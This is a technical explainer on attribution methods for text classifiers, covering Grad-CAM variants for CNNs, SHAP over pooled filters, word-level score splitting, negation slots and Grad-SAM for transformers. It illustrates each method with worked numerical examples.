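In *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) classified legal sentences with a network of roughly this type, using average pooling followed by fully connected layers. They wanted to know how the choice of embeddings affects which words a classifier relies on. One of their two datasets came from 50 decisions on disability claims by US veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The task was to sort the sentences by their role in the decision, such as stating evidence, citing a source or giving the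 legal rule.

Górski and colleagues trained the classifier with seven sets of embeddings. Some came from word2vec, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. Others came from BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT, where a word's embedding also depends on the words around it. They then counted the tokens in each sentence whose score was at least 15% of the top token's score.

| Embeddings | Accuracy | Tokens above the threshold |
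|---|---|---|
| word2vec, news | 70% | 53% |
| Law2vec (legal texts) | 69% | 60% |
| word2vec, court judgments, 200 numbers | 78% | 49% |
| word2vec, court judgments, 768 numbers | 79% | 48% |
| BERT | 84% | 48% |
| DistilBERT | 85% | 67% |
| DistilBERT, court judgments | 42% | 47% |

They interpret the last column as the share of the sentence that the network uses. That interpretation is safer for word2vec than for BERT. A BERT embedding already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a classifier could rely on a single position and still draw on every word.

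Górski and colleagues also measured how much the maps from different embeddings overlap, dividing the number of tokens that both maps highlight by the number that either highlights. The overlap was 65% between Law2vec and the 200-number embeddings from court judgments, but only 44% between the 768-number ones and DistilBERT. Chance alone would produce much of this overlap. Two maps that highlight a random 48% and 67% of the tokens would overlap by about 39%, ignoring differences between sentences, so the 44% is hardly a sign of agreement.

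In a further experiment, they collected the highlighted words from the training sentences into a list and then gave the classifier only words on that list. Accuracy stayed at 70% with the news embeddings and 85% with DistilBERT. This was a lenient test of whether Grad-CAM finds the words that matter, because a word highlighted in one training sentence can get onto the list and then stay in every sentence, and the maps highlight about half of all tokens. In their example, "However, this evidence does not make it clear and unmistakable" lost only its last word. They don't report how long the list was, or whether a list of equally many common words would have worked as well.

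### Grad-CAM-Text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, developed a version called Grad-CAM-Text for max-pooled networks with hidden layers. Their network has 50 filters each for widths of two, three and four words, max pooling, and a hidden layer of 150 units before the output. They trained it separately on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers.

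The method starts from the pooled numbers instead of the feature maps. Each pooled number $F_k$ comes from one n-gram, $N_k$, the best match for filter $k$ in the text. Its effect on class $c$ is the positive part of the gradient times the number itself:

$$E_{c,k} = \max\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_k},\, 0\right) F_k$$

The effect of a word $w$ is the sum of the effects of all the n-grams that contain it:

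$$E_c(w) = \sum_{k:\, w \in N_k} E_{c,k}$$

Finally, the method scores each n-gram that at least one filter picked out by adding up the effects of its words. It selects the n-grams with the highest scores, leaving out any that overlap. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the top three as evidence. For counter-evidence, they replaced the maximum in the first formula with a minimum and took the absolute value, so that only negative gradients counted.

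For "good start wonderful end", the gradient for the pooled number is 1 and the number is 4, so "wonderful" has a score of 4 and "good" has 0. A longer example is needed to show the other steps. Suppose three filters pick out n-grams in "not a truly funny film":

| N-gram | Pooled number | Gradient | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly funny | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a truly funny | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
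| not a | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

"Truly" and "funny" each belong to two n-grams with evidence, so each scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. "A" scores 1, and "not" and "film" score 0. The totals are 6 for "a truly funny", 5 for "truly funny" and 1 for "not a". The method selects "a truly funny" and drops the other two because they overlap with it. For counter-evidence, "not" and "a" score 2 each, and the method selects "not a" with a total of 4.

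The word scores for evidence add up to 6, but the filters contributed only 2.5. Each word in an n-gram receives the filter's full effect, so a three-word n-gram counts three times, whereas CAM² averages over the windows. The totals therefore no longer divide up the logit and are useful mainly for ranking. They are also biased towards longer n-grams, because an extra word can only add to the total. For example, "a truly funny" ranks above "truly funny" although its own filter had a smaller effect.

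Because Grad-CAM-Text treats positive and negative gradients separately, the same word can count as both evidence and counter-evidence, as "a" does here. Selvaraju and colleagues find counter-evidence in photographs by reversing the signs of all the gradients. Their method adds up the contributions of different filters before setting negative totals to zero, so no position can appear on both maps. Cai criticises LayerCAM, an image method that also discards negative gradients filter by filter, for confusing the ability to locate objects with explanation.

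In a review of kitchen tongs that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use as an example, the network gave the positive class a probability of just 51.4%. The evidence included "I wanted : These" and the counter-evidence included "not what I wanted", so "I wanted" appears in both. The evidence also included "comfortably in my hand", from a sentence saying that the handles *didn't* fit comfortably. The method may be accurately showing a mistake by the network here, rather than making its own. A filter that covers four words can respond to "comfortably in my hand" without the "didn't" that comes two words earlier.

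Hidden layers introduce a different kind of error. With a linear output, the gradient for a pooled number is constant, but with a hidden layer it can change with the number. Suppose two hidden units compute $F$ and $\max(0, F-2)$ from a pooled number $F$, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The logit then rises with $F$ until both reach 2, and stays at 2 for any larger $F$. If a phrase gives $F$ the value 4, the gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM-Text gives the phrase a score of 0. But without the phrase, $F$ and the logit would both be 0, so the whole logit of 2 depends on it. HiResCAM has the same weakness, so Draelos and Carin limit their guarantee to networks with a single fully connected layer at the end.

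For each filter, Grad-CAM-Text can highlight only an n-gram that the filter picked out, however many layers follow the pooling. That doesn't establish whether the highlights help people, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested with human participants.

### When another word takes over

Deleting "wonderful" from "good start wonderful end" lowers the maximum from 4 to 3, because "good" then has the highest value. The logit falls by only 1, although Grad-CAM-Text gave "wonderful" a score of 4. Deleting only "good" doesn't change the logit, and deleting both words lowers it by 4.

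These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. The score of 4 is the contribution to the logit that the output layer received from "wonderful". The drop of 1 is how much the logit depends on "wonderful" when the rest of the text stays the same. Someone who wanted to change the prediction by editing the review would need the second number, and would also need to know that "good" would supply the maximum if "wonderful" were removed.

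Ordinary Grad-CAM gives "good" a score. The 3 to 4 ratio between the two words' scores reflects how well each word matches the filter's pattern, which is useful for finding possible substitutes. But the map doesn't show that the network discarded one of the two matches, so a reader would reasonably conclude that "good" contributed to the logit.

Shapley values offer a compromise. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the logit when the words are added to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order. If "good" is added first, it raises the logit by 3 and "wonderful" raises it by 1. If "wonderful" is added first, it raises the logit by 4 and "good" adds nothing. The averages are 1.5 for "good" and 2.5 for "wonderful", which add up to the logit of 4 and give "good" some credit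 because it would raise the logit if "wonderful" were absent.

Cai shows that HiResCAM computes Shapley values for positions if one treats the logit as a linear function of the feature maps. In the example, this approximation leaves out "good", which gets a value of zero because the logit depends only on "wonderful" near the current values. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds second derivatives to improve the approximation, but they would be zero here because the logit is exactly linear until "good" overtakes "wonderful".

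In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with. They recommend that researchers report these choices along with the scores. For a max-pooled network, one such choice is whether the features are the words or the numbers left after pooling.

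### Shapley values over filters

Computing Shapley values for words takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every word. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) computes them for the pooled filter outputs instead. Its network for electronics reviews has 150 filters spanning one, two or three words, followed by max pooling and a linear output, with a sigmoid that turns the logit into a probability. The method assigns each filter's Shapley value to the n-gram that produced its pooled output. Because 150 filters still have far too many combinations to try them all, the method uses a sample.

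Several filters often pick out the same words. Zhao and colleagues add up the scores of identical n-grams and then merge overlapping ones. In one review, "extremely pleased", "am extremely pleased" and "extremely pleased with" become "am extremely pleased with", with a score of 3.749. Each filter counts only once in the merged scores, unlike in the word totals of Grad-CAM-Text, so merging doesn't change the overall total.

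To represent the absence of a filter's output, the method substitutes the values that the filter has in other texts. With a linear output, the Shapley value of filter $k$ for the logit then has a simple form:

$$\phi_k = w_k\,(F_k - \bar{F}_k)$$

where $\bar{F}_k$ is the filter's average over those other texts. If the filter in "good start wonderful end" has an average of 1, the score for "wonderful" is 3 instead of 4. "Good" still gets nothing, since the calculation begins after max pooling has already discarded it.

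This formula should apply to Zhao and colleagues' network. One filter's score is 1.192, too large to be a share of a probability, so the scores must refer to the logit, which is linear in the pooled numbers. If the formula does apply, Zhao and colleagues didn't need to sample combinations, because it gives the scores directly.

Comparing with an average also changes what a negative score means. Filter 86 has a score of 1.192 for "no problems" in one review and −0.206 for "never disconnect" in another. Its weight is the same in both, so the sign must have changed because the filter's value was above average in one review and below average in the other. Most likely, the filter responds to phrases like "no problems", and "never disconnect" was the closest match in the second review. The negative score would then reflect the lack of a better match rather than anything bad about "never disconnect"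 itself. In Grad-CAM-Text, which compares each pooled number with zero, the same phrase would count as weak evidence for the positive class.

Zhao and colleagues warn that substituting values from other texts can give poor results. The method varies each filter's value independently, but two filters that both respond to "extremely pleased" will usually be high or low together. This is not a problem with a linear output, because each filter's contribution doesn't depend on the others. In a network with hidden layers, the scores would depend partly on how the network responds to combinations of values that no real review produces.

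## From phrase scores to word scores

A filter gives one value to each n-gram, but most heat maps colour individual words. Methods therefore have to convert these values into word scores, and different ways of doing so can produce different maps of the same network. CAM² averages over the windows that contain a word, while Grad-CAM-Text gives the word the full effect of each selected n-gram. Under both rules, all the words in a window receive the same amount from it, regardless of which words the filter responded to.

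Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also needed phrase scores from two methods that score words, so they added up the scores of the words in each phrase. Getting word scores from a phrase score is harder because there is no equally obvious method.

### The effect of equal shares

The scores that Lee and colleagues report for "this film is actually quite entertaining" show how averaging can spread a high score to neighbouring words. Suppose that every window containing "entertaining" had the same score and every other window had a score of zero. A word's score would then depend only on how many windows it shares with "entertaining". Two words $d$ places apart share $h-d$ windows of width $h$, or none if $d$ is at least $h$. "Quite" is one place away, so it shares nine windows with "entertaining": two of width 3, three of width 4 and four of width 5.

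CAM² divides by the width of the window before adding up the three widths. The expected shares are therefore slightly different from the plain counts:

| Word | Windows shared with "entertaining" | Expected share | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | 0 | 0 | 0.0145 |
| film | 1 | 0.027 | 0.0291 |
| is | 3 | 0.087 | 0.1324 |
| actually | 6 | 0.191 | 0.2183 |
| quite | 9 | 0.296 | 0.2561 |
| entertaining | 12 | 0.400 | 0.3496 |

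The reported scores closely match those expected from the formula. This explanation is still an inference, because Lee and colleagues don't report the window scores, and "actually" and "quite" may well have contributed something of their own. But "is" scores nine times as high as "this", and its distance from "entertaining" could explain most of the difference.

### One part for each word

A filter's value is already a sum, which makes a more informative rule possible. A filter that spans $h$ words has a separate block of weights for each place in the window, so its value before the constant is

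$$\mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \mathbf{u}_k^{(j)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i+j-1}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_k^{(j)}$ is the block for the $j$-th word. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call these blocks slots and use each term of the sum as the score of one word.

In the earlier example of "truly funny", "truly" contributes 0.5 and "funny" contributes 3, and the constant of −0.5 brings the filter's value to 3. Splitting that value equally would give each word 1.5.

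The constant belongs to neither word. Jacovi and colleagues leave it out because it is the same for every n-gram and can't affect which one has the maximum. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, divide it equally between the words, which gives 0.25 for "truly" and 2.75 for "funny". Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the logit back through the network one layer at a time. At max pooling, the n-gram with the maximum receives the full amount, which is then divided among its words in proportion to their contributions.

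*Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) turns the contributions into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies each share by the filter's value. The shares here are 1/7 and 6/7, so the scores are 0.43 and 2.57.

The three rules barely differ in this example, but they can differ a lot when two words nearly cancel out. Suppose the words contribute 5 and −4.9 and the constant is 1, so the filter's value is 1.1. The rule of Arras and colleagues gives about 5.5 and −4.4. Under the rule of Cheng and colleagues, the shares are 50 and −49, and the scores are 55 and −53.9. Cheng and colleagues switch to equal shares when the contributions add up to almost zero, which would give both words 0.55. A tiny change in an embedding could therefore move the second word from −53.9 to 0.55. Arras and colleagues add a small stabilising term to avoid dividing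 by numbers near zero. The larger this term, the closer their rule comes to equal sharing.

Splitting a filter's score by word leaves open whether the filter detects a phrase or several separate words. Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested both interpretations on IMDB reviews. He found the words to which each slot in a filter responds most strongly and replaced the network with simple rules based on them. In one version, a filter counted as active only when such words occurred together in the right order, while in the other, any one of the words was enough. For a network with filters up to five words wide, the phrase rules reached 82.0% accuracy and the single-word rules 81.6%, compared with 87.8% for the network itself. When the network had only one-word filters, the rules reached 83.0% and the network 83.4%. Libovický concludes that neither interpretation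 of the wider filters is entirely correct. One would expect this because a filter sums its responses to individual words, so a strong response to one can make up for a weak response to another.

### Phrases that win by default

With max pooling, every filter selects an n-gram from every text, even if the text contains nothing like the filter's pattern. Jacovi and colleagues call a selected n-gram deliberate if its score is high, and accidental if its score is low and it was selected only because nothing else scored higher. An explanation that lists every selected n-gram mixes accidental n-grams with deliberate ones.

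To separate them, Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold for each filter. They assigned the filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. They then ran the network on many texts and recorded, for each text, the filter's pooled value and whether the network predicted the filter's class. A threshold's purity is the share of texts with pooled values at or above it that the network assigned to the filter's class.

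Suppose a positive filter has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six texts, and the network labels the texts with 3, 5 and 6 as positive. At a threshold of 2, five texts have values at or above the threshold and the network labels three of them as positive, so the purity is 60%. At a threshold of 3, it is three out of four, or 75%. Jacovi and colleagues used the lowest threshold with a purity of 75%, which would be 3 here.

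They tested the thresholds by setting every pooled value below its threshold to zero. On the MR film reviews, this discarded about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy improved slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it evidently contributed little to the network's predictions.

This is good evidence that many of the winning n-grams don't matter for accuracy, but accuracy is an average over many texts. In a single review, values below the threshold still add to the logit, so the shorter explanation no longer accounts for all of it, and discarding several values could change a close prediction. Thresholding also requires a linear output layer, which is why Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left it out of their comparison.

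Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of thresholds with a small network of ten filters trained on electronics reviews. One positive review says that the product "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six filters belong to the negative class, and each had to select a phrase even though the review contains no complaints. One selected "good protection", with a value of 2.11. Another selected a window ending in "fits perfectly", with a value of 0.92, while a positive filter gave the same window 4.12. Without thresholds, "good protection" would count as evidence against the positive label.

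In a negative review of another product, one of the positive filters selected "overall a bad". Splitting the phrase's value by word gives 2.53 for "overall", 1.4 for "a" and −1.16 for "bad", so the filter responded to "overall" in spite of "bad". The thresholds removed this phrase and left "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product".

### Filters with several patterns

Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter can detect several unrelated kinds of phrase, so a list of its best matches may not describe it fully. They grouped each filter's deliberate n-grams by how the value was spread over the slots. For a positive filter from a network trained on Yelp reviews, 83% of the n-grams were phrases like "was super intriguing", where the last word contributed most. The other 17% were phrases like "go wrong when", where nearly all of the value came from the first two words.

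"Go wrong" is a sign of praise in these reviews because it mostly occurs in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". A heat map that marks it as positive would look like a mistake but correctly reflect the filter. The filter covers only three words, so when it matches "go wrong when", it misses the word before "go", such as "can't". It would give "go wrong when" the same value in a complaint about everything that can go wrong when you order online.

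Slot scores are less reliable for combinations of words that the network rarely encounters. Jacovi and colleagues compared each filter's best n-gram in a large collection of text with the n-gram made by choosing the highest-scoring word for each slot. In the electronics network, the real n-grams scored 30% lower on average. One filter's highest-scoring phrases include "still working perfect" and "works as good", yet "crt", an old type of screen, scores higher in its first slot than "works" does. Jacovi and colleagues explain that an n-gram with "crt" in that slot seldom has the maximum score, so the score for "crt" there is essentially random. A word list built from a filter's weights alone can therefore contain noise. This may be why one of Libovický's negative filters has "heather" and "pasolini" in the same slot as "boredom".

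### Negation inside a filter

The reason that real phrases don't score highly in every slot may also be that some slots serve to rule words out. To find such slots, Jacovi and colleagues took a filter's best n-grams and looked for others that differ by one word but fall below the threshold. One filter from the electronics network gives these values:

| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
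|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |
| is only good | 2.30 | −2.82 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

"Pleased" contributes 5.05 with or without "not", but "not" subtracts 3.4, and the total drops from 9.5 to 4.24. Equal sharing would give each word in "'m not pleased" a third of 4.24, about 1.41, so "not" and "pleased" would look equally positive. Grad-CAM-Text would also treat them alike. *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (2020) ranks words by summing absolute values over all filters and slots. This removes the sign, so "not" and "pleased" could both rank as important without any indication that their effects are opposite.

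The penalty for "not" is −2.6 in the first slot of the window, −3.4 in the second and −2.49 in the third. The filter also penalises words that merely weaken praise, such as "only" and "probably".

Even so, the filter doesn't reverse the meaning of the next word. It only adds numbers, so "'m not upset" would get 2.59 − 3.4 − 1.14 = −1.95, which is even lower than the score for "'m really upset". The network needs other filters to treat "not upset" or "not bad" as mild praise.

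Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found filters of this kind in a version of Kim's network with 256 filters, each three to six words wide. They measured how much of each word's attribution passes through each filter by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. Three filters stood out for "not good" in "this is not good". They then ran the network on about 4,000 sentences from SST to see what else these filters respond to. The top sentences contained negations, weakened praise such as "mildly amusing" and a few apparent errors. The filters for "not bad" were more consistent and picked out phrases like "never boring" and "never fails". This evidence comes from reading the top sentences, but it supports the view that some filters specialise in negation.

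Libovický is more doubtful that wider filters capture complex phrases, because he found fewer function words among the words he extracted from them. But he extracted only the words with the highest responses, so his lists could not have revealed a slot that penalises "not".

A network can also react to "not" without connecting it to another word. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, Koupaee and Wang (2018) compared heat maps of sentences with and without "not" and concluded that their network captures negation. But its filters are one word wide, so it can't use word order. With max pooling, "not" affects a filter's pooled value only if it produces that filter's highest value in the sentence.

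How negation appears in an explanation depends on the type of filter. If a negative filter gives "not good" a high value, the phrase can be the filter's maximum, and the map will highlight it. If "not" lowers a positive filter's value for "not pleased", the phrase may fall below the maximum and disappear from the map. Suppose a review contains "'m not pleased", with a value of 4.24, and the filter's best match elsewhere has a value of 5. The pooled value is then 5, and "'m not pleased" gets no score from this filter. With "really" in place of "not", the pooled value would have been 9.5. The word "not" lowered the pooled value by 4.5, but a map of the n-grams with the maximum values doesn't show this.

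Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg therefore propose marking such phrases separately. They look for n-grams that would have passed the threshold if not for a strongly negative slot. Their released code does not include this search, so anyone who wants to see the suppressed phrases has to write it.

### Wider spans in deeper networks

Splitting a filter by word is exact only when the filter is applied directly to the embeddings. In a deeper network, each position in the last layer depends on $L(h-1)+1$ consecutive words, where $L$ is the number of layers and $h$ is the width of the filters. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used up to 29 layers on text split into single characters. Even with filters three characters wide and no pooling between layers, each position in the last layer would depend on 59 characters, or roughly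 ten English words.

According to *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014), a filter in a higher layer can respond to a combination of several separate n-grams rather than one continuous phrase. Dividing the filter's value equally over the whole stretch of text would also give a share to the words between them.

The score may also go to the wrong word. Suppose a network has two layers of three-word filters, and each filter puts all its weight on the leftmost of its three positions. In "a wonderful film to watch", the response to "wonderful" moves one position to the right in each layer and reaches "to". CAM would still divide the logit exactly among the positions of the last layer, but it would highlight "to" instead of "wonderful".

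This example is artificial, but researchers have described the same problem in image networks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that CAM assumes each position in a feature map describes the same spot in the picture. In the worst case, the map can miss the pixel responsible for the prediction. *FAME* (2026) reports that in two deeper face recognition networks, positions at the top of the feature map gathered information from the centre of the face, while a shallower network stayed closer to the matching regions. A sentiment classifier has labels only for whole texts, so its training doesn't require a position to represent the word at that position.

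Relevance propagation can continue through the additional layers down to the words. It has to apply a sharing rule at each layer, and the choice of rule matters more than with a single layer.

### Words split into tokens

When a model's tokens are smaller than words, the method must instead combine several token scores into one word score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens, which keeps the total the same. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest token score to compare methods with words that people marked.

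Adding up a word's token scores and taking their maximum can give results with opposite signs. Suppose a model splits "unfunny" into "un", with a score of −4 for the positive class, and "funny", with a score of 3. The sum is −1, which is weak evidence against a positive review, but the maximum is 3, which is evidence for one. A sum can also favour words with many tokens, while an average would dilute the score of a word in which only one token matters.

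Uneven scores within a word may be informative. *DePass* (2025) introduces an attribution method for language models. It gives the example of "Catalonia", split into "Catal" and "onia", and suggests that a high score on one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the full word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) computes attributions for both words and tokens to test whether combining the tokens makes the scores less faithful.

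The choice matters particularly in languages that express negation inside a word. In Turkish, "beğenmedim" means "I didn't like it", and the syllable "me" in the middle is the negation. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) uses tokens that follow such meaningful parts of words, and its example heat maps show strong scores for the negating parts. A single score for the whole word would hide the negation, much as equal sharing hides the "not" in "'m not pleased".

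## Transformer classifiers

In a text CNN, each value in a feature map depends on a limited number of neighbouring words. In a transformer such as BERT, the result at each position can depend on every word in the text, even in the first layer. Many transformer classifiers also base their output on a single position that doesn't correspond to any word. Both properties make it harder to say what a class activation map of a transformer would show.

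### Self-attention and the classification token

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The central step in each layer is self-attention. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions and turns the results into attention weights:

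$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. The weights in each row of $A$ are positive and add up to 1, so $\mathbf{o}_i$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions. A skip connection adds this result to the input vector at position $i$, and a small network then processes each position separately.

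Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single review produces 144 attention matrices.

Before the first word, BERT inserts an artificial token, the classification token. It is the same in every text, but attention brings information from the words to its position. The output layer uses only the vector at this position after the last layer, $L$:

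$$S_c = b_c + \mathbf{w}^c \cdot \mathbf{h}^L_{\text{cls}}$$

Researchers have often used the attention weights in the classification token's row as word scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that these weights leave out most of the network, including the value vectors. The weights are also the same for every class, so a word with a large weight could count against the predicted label.

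### How words mix

Some transformer classifiers average the final vectors instead of using a classification token. The CAM formula applies to them unchanged and divides the logit exactly among the positions. But self-attention mixes information from other words into each final vector, so a position's score doesn't measure the contribution of the word at that position alone.

Suppose each word's vector is a single number, 4 for "wonderful" and 0 for "film", and the output weight is 1. In each layer, attention averages the two vectors, and a skip connection adds this average to each of them. After one layer, the vectors are 4 + 2 = 6 and 0 + 2 = 2. The logit is their average, 4, and CAM gives "wonderful" a score of 6 and "film" a score of 2. "Film" now has a quarter of the total, although its embedding contributed nothing. After a second layer the scores are 10 and 6, and after a third they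 are 18 and 14. With each added layer, the two words' shares get closer to equal.

Deep convolutional networks have the same problem, but only within a limited stretch of text. Eshghi and colleagues warn that replacing feature maps with tokens or attention matrices is a substantive change, because attention doesn't keep information local as convolution does.

The example probably exaggerates the mixing in a trained model. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on BERT in which information flowed through skip connections about three times as often as through attention heads, so a position should keep much of the information about its own word. It also cites evidence that the vectors in a text become more alike in deeper layers, which makes a position a weaker guide to its word there.

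### Gradients in the last layer

With a classification token, a further problem arises in the last layer. The output layer ignores every other final vector, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{h}^L_i} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{w}^c & \text{if } i \text{ is the classification token} \\ \mathbf{0} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To apply Grad-CAM here, one can treat the $k$-th numbers of all the vectors as feature map $k$. Averaging its gradients over $N$ positions gives a weight of $w_k^c/N$. Before the cut at zero, the score at position $i$ is then

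$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{N}\, h^L_{i,k} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{w}^c\cdot\mathbf{h}^L_i$$

Grad-CAM applies the output weights to all the final vectors, although the classifier used only one. It has the same averaging flaw with max pooling.

In an invented example, the output weights for the positive class are (1, −1), there is no constant, and the text is "dull plot". The logit is 2 − 1 = 1.

| | Classification token | dull | plot |
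|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM, gradients averaged over all positions | 0.33 | −1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, gradients averaged over the words only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times value at each position | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the average includes the classification token, "plot" gets the highest score, even though changing its final vector would not affect the logit. When the average leaves that token out, the whole map is zero. HiResCAM multiplies position by position and assigns the entire logit to the classification token, which is correct for this layer but doesn't show which words mattered.

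The blank map also occurs in practice. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to a transformer that cuts a photograph into patches and treats each patch as a token. Averaging the gradients over the patches could make the final layer's maps nearly blank.

Gradients at the input to the last layer generally aren't zero, because attention in that layer carries the values of the input vectors to the classification token. But these vectors have already been through $L-1$ rounds of mixing across tokens. Using gradients at the embeddings avoids this mixing, since each embedding belongs to a single token. The gradient then has to approximate the whole network, however, which increases the risk of misestimating a word's contribution.

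In the last layer, only the classification token's row of the attention matrix affects the logit, because the other rows only change vectors that the output layer ignores. In earlier layers, every row can affect the logit, so methods that use gradients of attention weights often draw on several layers.

### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, combine the attention matrices from all layers and heads with their gradients. The method runs a text through the trained classifier and computes the gradient $G_{ij}$ of the logit with respect to each attention weight. It replaces negative gradients with zero, multiplies the rest by the attention weights and averages the results. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $N$ tokens, the score of token $j$ is

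$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{lm}_{ij}\,\max\left(G^{lm}_{ij},\,0\right)$$

The reason for multiplying attention by its gradient follows from the formula for self-attention. Since $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the sum of the terms $A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$,

$$A_{ij}\,G_{ij} = \left(A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j\right)\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{o}_i}$$

The term in brackets is the part of the result at position $i$ that came from position $j$. The product estimates how much this part contributed to the logit, so the gradient accounts for the values that raw attention weights leave out.

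*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) derives the same product as a first-order approximation of the logit, starting from attention weights of zero. That starting point is artificial because the weights in each row always sum to 1. If the gradients in a row were all 5, shifting attention from one word to another would not change the logit (to first order), yet every word would still get a positive score from that row.

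This example shows the whole calculation for a classifier that has two layers with one head each and labels the text "not dull" positive. All the numbers below are invented. The rows and columns stand for the classification token, "not" and "dull", in that order.

$$A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

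$$A^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower rows of $G^2$ are zero because this is the last layer. The score for a word comes from its column:

| Row | Product for "not" | Product for "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |
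| Layer 1, "not" | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| Sum of the positive products | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Grad-SAM score (divided by 2 × 1 × 3) | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Score with negative products included | 0.40 | −0.23 |

Grad-SAM gives "dull" a small positive score even though the word's products add up to a negative number. Barkan and colleagues remove the negative gradients because they found that many attention weights in BERT are close to zero and have negative gradients, and the sum of these products could outweigh the few large weights with positive gradients. In their tests, the method did better with the negative gradients removed. However, removing them means that a map can't show "dull" as counter-evidence, or distinguish a word with mixed effects from one with a weak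 positive effect.

The direction of the sum also matters. Barkan and colleagues define $A_{ij}$ as the attention that token $i$ receives from token $j$, and add up each row. But their formula for the attention matrix compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, so in the usual layout row $i$ holds the attention from $i$ to the others. Adding up those rows would give 0.13 for "not" and 0.20 for "dull", reversing their order. Their stated aim is to find words that receive attention, so they clearly mean the columns, but a programmer who copied the formula could easily add up the rows instead.

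For tasks with several classes, Barkan and colleagues explain the logit of the true class, so when the classifier is wrong, the map shows support for a label other than the predicted one. For two classes, they use a single logit. If that logit is high for positive reviews, Grad-SAM highlights words that favour the positive label, even in a review that the model labels negative. Explaining the negative label would require reversing the sign of the logit first, which they don't mention.

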